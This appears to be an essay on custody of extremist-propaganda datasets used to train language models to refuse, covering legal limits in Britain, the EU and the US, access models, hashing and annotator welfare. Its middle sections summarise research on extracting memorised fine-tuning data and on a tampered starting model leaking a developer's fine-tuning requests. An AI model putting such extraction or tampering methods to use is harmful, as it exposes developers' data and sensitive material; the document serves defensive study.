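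A filter usually outputs a label or a score, so users can extract little propaganda from it. But its training files may contain more extremist text than any other format, and a propagandist who obtains the filter can test drafts privately and publish the ones it passes. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in 2019 when it released a detector for GPT-2 text. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that people with access to the detector could get better at evading it.

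### How much fine-tuning data researchers have recovered

Researchers need a model's training data to measure how much of it the model leaks, which rules out most commercial models. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used OLMo 2, whose developer publishes the data. They generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the closest match to each text among the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples.

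Many of the texts were close copies. In one, the model reproduced a maths question and its worked solution but changed all four wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. Standard character matching scored the two texts at 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for near-verbatim memorisation. A separate model that compares meaning scored them at 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have missed at least 90% of what they recovered.

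They also showed that the recovered data was useful for training. They trained a smaller version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples, after some filtering, and it did about as well on most benchmarks as a version trained on the original data. The clearest exception was an instruction-following test, where it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the other version.

For extremist material, this suggests that a developer should look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, because a recruitment leaflet still works when reworded. But similarity of meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation, because much propaganda follows a formula and a model could write something very close to a leaflet in the dataset without having memorised it. Whether the text was memorised does not matter when testing if the model is dangerous, but a developer testing whether the dataset has leaked needs the control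 model for this test too.

Barbero and colleagues found that a model was more likely to memorise an example if the data contained several versions of it, or if the earlier training data contained similar texts. Propaganda probably meets both conditions, because extremist movements often repeat themselves and ordinary web data already contains a good deal of their writing. Removing near-duplicates before training should help, though it would also remove some of the variety in wording that the model needs.

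More surprisingly, a model trained with reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This kind of training does not explicitly aim to make the questions more probable, but the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues do not know why. If something similar happens in SFT, masking a request would make the model less likely to memorise a leaflet pasted into it, but might not prevent this entirely.

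None of the study's examples were chosen for extremist content, and the researchers did not try to recover the preference pairs used in a later stage of OLMo 2's training. Their approach also does not carry over directly to closed models. If a dataset pairs plain requests with refusals, someone who recovered all of it would have only a list of things the model refuses to do and the text of the refusals.

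Hosting the model doesn't remove the risk entirely, because developers often start from a model that somebody else made. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a supplier who had tampered with a model before release could extract the data a developer later used to fine-tune it. The supplier could do so just by querying the finished model, perfectly recovering up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning requests in realistic conditions and 94.9% in more favourable ones. The experiments covered four widely used models and two datasets.

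This leak is a demonstration by researchers, and it depends on the supplier of the starting model being dishonest. It exposes the requests in the training data, so the harm would be small for plain requests ("write a leaflet for the Lake Party") and serious for requests with whole leaflets pasted in. A developer can reduce the risk by starting from a model whose origin it trusts, and by including long extremist passages only where the task needs them, as translation does.

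### What research papers disclose

Researchers who study extremist text have good reason to show some of it, because readers can't judge whether a label is right without seeing what the annotator saw. Nikolaev and Mattheis reproduce the texts they analysed, which range from one paragraph to about four pages, and Solaiman and colleagues print samples of what the four Middlebury models wrote.

The harm from this is probably small. Nikolaev and Mattheis took their texts from a corpus that was already public, so they mainly added an expert's opinion of each one. The 2019 samples are short and partly incoherent. A paper that printed convincing new propaganda from a current model would be different, because it would be publishing that text for the first time. Researchers could usually make the same point by paraphrasing the text or quoting a few words.

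A paper can also let readers reconstruct a dataset it doesn't print. Anyone with XGUARD's template and its short list of variables could rebuild all 3,840 requests. The requests contain no propaganda, so they are of little use to an extremist. But a developer could train on them, deliberately or not, which makes them a poor test for future models.

### How much danger a leak would add

Much of the propaganda in a refusal dataset would already be public. The strongest reason not to worry much about theft is that a determined group has its own archive. Islamic State, for example, already has its own magazines. Solaiman and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-2. They wrote that once OpenAI had described the model, secrecy was no longer a workable strategy because motivated people could build their own.

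A stolen collection would save the most time for outsiders, such as a hoaxer or a government that wants to imitate several movements at once. Sympathisers would gain less because they already know where their movement publishes. Nikolaev and Mattheis's figures suggest that about one web document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, so someone reading at random would have to go through about two million documents to find 1,000 of them.

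Established groups would gain more from the labels, which show which texts a developer considers explicit propaganda and which it treats as protected speech. They can't learn this from their own archives. With a few thousand graded examples, a propagandist could learn to write just below the threshold for explicit propaganda. New synthetic text would also help these groups, because platforms have no fingerprint for it. These fears are plausible but remain inferences, and Baele describes extremists' use of generative AI so far as "sporadic and disjointed".

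Better models have made a stolen dataset less necessary for producing propaganda than it was in 2019. The Middlebury team had to fine-tune GPT-2 to get usable propaganda, whereas Tech Against Terrorism got a tribute to a named terrorist from an altered Alibaba model just by asking. A stolen dataset would now mostly make the propaganda more authentic. Baele argues that authenticity matters because extremists use a specialised vocabulary and quickly spot an outsider who gets it wrong. The dataset would most help small movements that models know little about, whose material developers also have the best reason to collect.

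Passages that the model leaks are probably less dangerous than stolen files. Anyone with the skill to extract a memorised leaflet from an open-weight model could more easily remove its refusals and ask for a new one. The exception is text that was never public, such as material from a police investigation or propaganda that the developer generated for training. Developers could avoid most of that risk by never using such text as a target response.

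The safest format to store is a plain request paired with a refusal. But Jose and colleagues got their lowest propaganda rate with ORPO, which needs a complete piece of propaganda for every request. ORPO did slightly better than SFT on that measure and more clearly better on the number of propaganda techniques. A developer who copied their design for terrorist content would have to keep about 1,000 finished pieces of terrorist propaganda for that improvement.

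## Storing and sharing the dataset within the law

Before a developer stores 1,000 pieces of terrorist propaganda, it has to check whether holding them is legal. Britain restricts both possessing and sharing some of this material, the European Union's main regulation restricts publishing it, and the United States restricts much less. None of the laws described here mentions training a model to refuse.

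### Possession in Britain

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, possess or view online any information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

The offence concerns useful information, so it probably doesn't cover a Lake Party leaflet that only argues for expelling the neighbours, but it probably does cover one that also advises on choosing targets. A developer who only wants to train against propaganda can therefore lower the legal risk by cutting operational passages before storing the rest.

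A defendant can rely on a reasonable excuse. The section's examples include journalism, academic research and having no reason to believe that the document contained such information, but other excuses can count too. A university team is fairly well protected. A company would have to argue that training a model to refuse is also a reasonable excuse. That seems a good argument, but only a court could settle it. The section doesn't define academic research, so it is unclear whether work in a company's own laboratory counts as such.

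### Sharing in Britain

Section 2 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, in its February 2023 text, deals with passing material on, and also has a maximum sentence of 15 years. It covers giving or lending someone a terrorist publication, transmitting its contents electronically, providing a service through which others can obtain it, and possessing it with a view to doing any of these. Emailing a file to an annotator is this kind of conduct. Sharing a list of web addresses instead of the texts may be too, since the list helps people obtain them.

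The conduct is an offence only if the person intends to encourage or assist terrorism, or is reckless about having that effect. The material must also count as a terrorist publication in the circumstances in which the person shares it. One test is whether a reasonable person would be likely to understand it as encouraging terrorism among some or all of the people it may reach. Praise for a past attack can meet this test if readers would take it as an invitation to do the same.

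Suppose a Lake Party leaflet praises an attack on the far shore. If a developer sends it to three annotators with a labelling guide, it is hard to see the leaflet as encouraging them to attack anyone. If the developer posts the same file on an open website, it may reach the party's sympathisers, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that it encouraged any of them.

Section 2 has no defence for research, but defendants have a defence if they can show that the material did not express their views or have their endorsement, and that this was clear in all the circumstances. Most developers of a refusal dataset could show this. But the defence covers only material that encourages terrorism, not material that is useful for carrying it out. It also fails if the prosecution proves that the defendant intended to encourage terrorism.

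A developer who publishes the dataset online can also lose the defence by ignoring a police notice that requires them to take the material down or change it. If the developer fails to comply within two working days without a reasonable excuse, the law treats them as having endorsed the material. A developer who complies but later republishes the same text, for example in a new version of the dataset, may lose the defence without receiving a second notice.

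### What Britain's reviewer has recommended

The most relevant official opinion is in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), by Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. Hall considered seven kinds of terrorist harm that might result from generative AI and whether existing terrorism law was adequate for them. He concluded that radicalisation by chatbots was the most difficult problem and that the government should consider a new offence based on race hatred.

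The UK's terror laws watchdog suggested a ban on creating or possessing certain computer programs, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. He argues in TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation* that new laws will be needed if "malicious or misguided individuals persist in training terrorist chatbots".

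Hall is concerned here with people who train models to promote terrorism, but a broadly worded ban could also affect developers who train models to refuse. A developer might fine-tune a model on propaganda to generate rejected responses for training, or remove a model's refusals to test how durable they are. Possessing either model could become an offence unless the new law took the developer's purpose into account.

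The existing law may change too. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation says on his website that the government has commissioned him to review section 1 of the 2006 Act. That section covers published statements that encourage terrorism, and its test is much like the one in section 2.

Neither section 58 nor section 2 clearly covers commercial model training, and Hall's main recommendations don't address it. A careful company probably runs little risk of prosecution. Hall saw no evidence in his review of 2023 that the authorities had applied terrorism law clumsily or heavy-handedly. He also observes that proposals to ban groups for extremism tend to fail because nobody can define it satisfactorily in law, so much of what an annotator would label extremist is outside the terrorism laws. A cautious legal department may well veto the project anyway, because a low risk of prosecution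 doesn't amount to permission.

### Publication in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* applies to hosting services that make users' material available to the public. National authorities can order a host to remove terrorist content throughout the Union within one hour. FRA, the Union's agency for fundamental rights, explains that the regulation doesn't apply to material people share privately.

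A dataset that researchers must register to download still counts as public if the website admits everyone who fills in the form, but not if a person decides whom to admit. Approving applicants individually therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

A public dataset may still be lawful. The regulation excludes material published for research, education, or preventing or countering terrorism, and requires an assessment of the publication's "true purpose". This exception applies whoever the publisher is, so a company that released a dataset to help others train refusals could reasonably claim it.

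The regulation neither covers nor authorises private commercial training. Each member state also has its own criminal law, so a developer would have to check whether possessing the material is an offence there.

One rule directly limits the supply of training data. Hosts must keep the terrorist content they remove for six months, but they may use these copies only for appeals and complaints, or for preventing, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. A company that runs both a social network and a chatbot therefore may not be able to train the chatbot on them. It could argue that the training prevents terrorist offences, but the link is indirect.

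### The American contrast

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most extremist propaganda. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can't punish people for advocating violence unless they aim to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Keeping an archive of propaganda is therefore generally lawful, and a company doesn't have to qualify as an academic researcher to keep one.

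The main risk comes from the ban on material support for foreign terrorist organisations. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld this ban even for training and advice meant to help such groups pursue peaceful aims. Buying an archive from a group might count as support, though copying its magazine gives it nothing. An American company with annotators in Britain also has to consider British law, because they would view the material there.

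### Five decisions about custody

GIFCT's working group doesn't explain how developers should look after such datasets. The decisions below follow mostly from the laws above and the ways data can leak.

Training on plain requests paired with refusals doesn't require full extremist texts, so a developer could reasonably start with those pairs and collect full texts only if tests show that the model still writes propaganda.

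The developer decides who may see the texts. Annotators have to read them, but the engineers who run the training usually don't. A short list of approved people, with a written reason for each person's access, helps to show that the developer was not reckless and did not endorse the material.

The third decision is where to run the training. Machines without an internet connection are safest but may be too expensive for a large model. Wherever it runs, training creates additional copies, including backups, files split into tokens, and any sample texts the engineers save. The developer should treat all of these as part of the dataset. Saved versions of the model need similar care because they may contain memorised passages.

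A useful log of the dataset records who opened each item and why, and which training runs used it. If the log identifies items by a fingerprint instead of quoting them, it doesn't become another copy of the propaganda. The log could also help the developer prove in court its purpose in holding the material.

The developer has to decide when to destroy the copies. The European Union's six-month rule for removed content is a useful model, although it doesn't apply to a private training set. Under that rule, hosts may extend the period only if an authority or court requests it for ongoing proceedings. A developer could similarly set an expiry date and require a written reason for any extension.

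Destroying the texts early prevents anyone from correcting the labels, repeating the experiment or training the next model on them. One compromise is to delete the propaganda and keep the requests, labels and fingerprints. These are enough to repeat supervised fine-tuning on refusals, but not preference training. Deleting the files does not remove passages that the model has memorised.

### Ways of giving others access

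Several developers could share one dataset instead of each building its own. The options differ mainly in who ends up holding the texts.

| Access model | What a developer receives | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The full dataset | Anyone | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Academic licence, as for XGUARD | The requests | Academic researchers | Companies can't use it commercially |
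| Supply on request, as by Jose and colleagues | Pairs of articles | Applicants whom the researchers approve | Each approval creates another copy |
| Trusted intermediary | A trained model or test scores | Developers that the intermediary accepts | Developers may have to hand over their models |
| Hash sharing | Fingerprints of known files | Member companies | Fingerprints can't train a model to refuse |

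Abishethvarman and colleagues license XGUARD for academic research and prohibit commercial use. This seems backwards, because only developers can put the defence into their products. The licence matters less than it might, since a company could write better requests itself.

Jose and colleagues offer their fine-tuning data on request for research and development only, which could include commercial work. Their ethics statement gives no criteria for approving requests. That may be adequate for articles about Brexit, half of them written by a model, but anyone sharing terrorist propaganda this way would need to check who was asking for it and how they planned to store it.

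Permission from the people who compiled a dataset doesn't settle the rights of those who wrote the texts or whose personal details appear in them. GIFCT's working group lists legal and privacy constraints among the obstacles to cooperation between organisations.

A trusted intermediary would keep the dataset and do the training or testing for developers. Testing would be easier, because the developer could give the intermediary ordinary access to its chatbot and receive only scores. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark already does roughly this kind of testing with questions about terrorism, but it doesn't cover training.

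To have the intermediary train a closed model, a company would have to hand over the model's parameters, its most valuable asset, or let the intermediary work on its premises. Open-weight developers risk less because they publish their parameters anyway. The intermediary could train a small set of extra parameters on the public model, as Jose and colleagues did with Llama 3.1, and send back only those, so the developer would never need to see the propaganda.

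This arrangement reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove every risk. The intermediary's collection would be an attractive target for thieves, and the extra parameters might contain memorised passages. British law defines a publication as "an article or record of any description" containing matter to be read, heard or looked at. It is unclear whether that could include model parameters from which someone can extract a leaflet.

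### Why fingerprints aren't enough

Companies already share hashes of terrorist files, partly so they can cooperate without exchanging the files themselves. Macdonald and colleagues describe two kinds. A cryptographic hash looks random and reveals nothing about the file, but changing the file even slightly produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash records the main visual patterns in an image or video, so it still matches after small changes.

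Perceptual hashes are the more robust kind, but they are less secure. An attacker may be able to use one to reconstruct the original image. An attacker can also create an image with the same hash as a company's logo and get it into the shared database, after which platforms would block the logo. Tech Against Terrorism warns in *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* that extremists could use generative AI to turn one image or video into thousands of variants that evade matching.

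Developers can't use cryptographic or perceptual hashes to train a model to refuse, because training needs the tokens of a text and a hash contains none. A model couldn't learn patterns from cryptographic hashes, because two leaflets that differ by a comma have unrelated hashes. A perceptual hash preserves some information about how an image looks, but not the argument in its caption.

A developer who already has the texts can still use hashes to check whether a file found online is an exact copy of one in the dataset. Two organisations can also compare hashes of their training and test items, without exchanging any text, to find exact duplicates that would make the test too easy. They would need another method to find paraphrases.

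### The people who read it

The evidence that extremist material harms those who review it comes mainly from content moderators, and it is less clear how it affects someone who labels text for a few weeks. The ethics statements from the two direct experiments don't help much, because neither gives hours of exposure or any measure of distress. Abishethvarman and colleagues report fair pay and several review sessions to check the labels. Jose and colleagues used volunteers and held regular discussions with them.

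Macdonald and colleagues recommend minimum standards for moderators' wellbeing and more work on tools to protect them. Some tools blur parts of an image, and others let a moderator ask questions about an image without looking at it. These tools are less suitable for labelling text. A model could summarise a leaflet and warn the annotator about graphic passages, but the annotator would still have to read the actual words to recognise a coded slogan.

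A developer can limit how much each annotator reads in a day, offer counselling and let annotators decline particular material. It should also check the annotators' legal position, since section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone in Britain who views online information useful to a terrorist, including a freelancer working from home.

### Small developers

A small company is subject to the same criminal law as a large one but may have no extremism specialist, secure computing facility or in-house lawyer. GIFCT's working group considers small AI start-ups particularly vulnerable to misuse and reports that few of them take part in joint measures.

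Most of the available help is for platforms that need to find and remove posts. Macdonald and colleagues point small platforms to GIFCT's hash database and to Tech Against Terrorism's alerts, knowledge-sharing platform and European training programme. That programme is one of three projects the European Commission funded to help small companies comply with the regulation. GIFCT's database is for members, so companies that can't join have to look for other partners. Small platforms can also buy a ready-made moderation tool, though they should ask what data the supplier trained it on. Tech Against Terrorism proposes using generative AI to moderate content on platforms that can't afford their own systems.

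None of these services provides labelled texts for training a chat model to refuse, though the tagged dataset that GIFCT plans for its members might eventually help.

For now, a small developer's best option is probably to start from an open-weight model that already refuses most extremist requests, as LLaMA 3 did in the XGUARD tests. The developer can then fine-tune it on plain extremist requests paired with refusals and similar lawful requests paired with helpful answers. This requires no archive of propaganda and avoids most of the legal difficulty. The developer could spend the money it saves on specialists to write the requests and read a sample of the answers.
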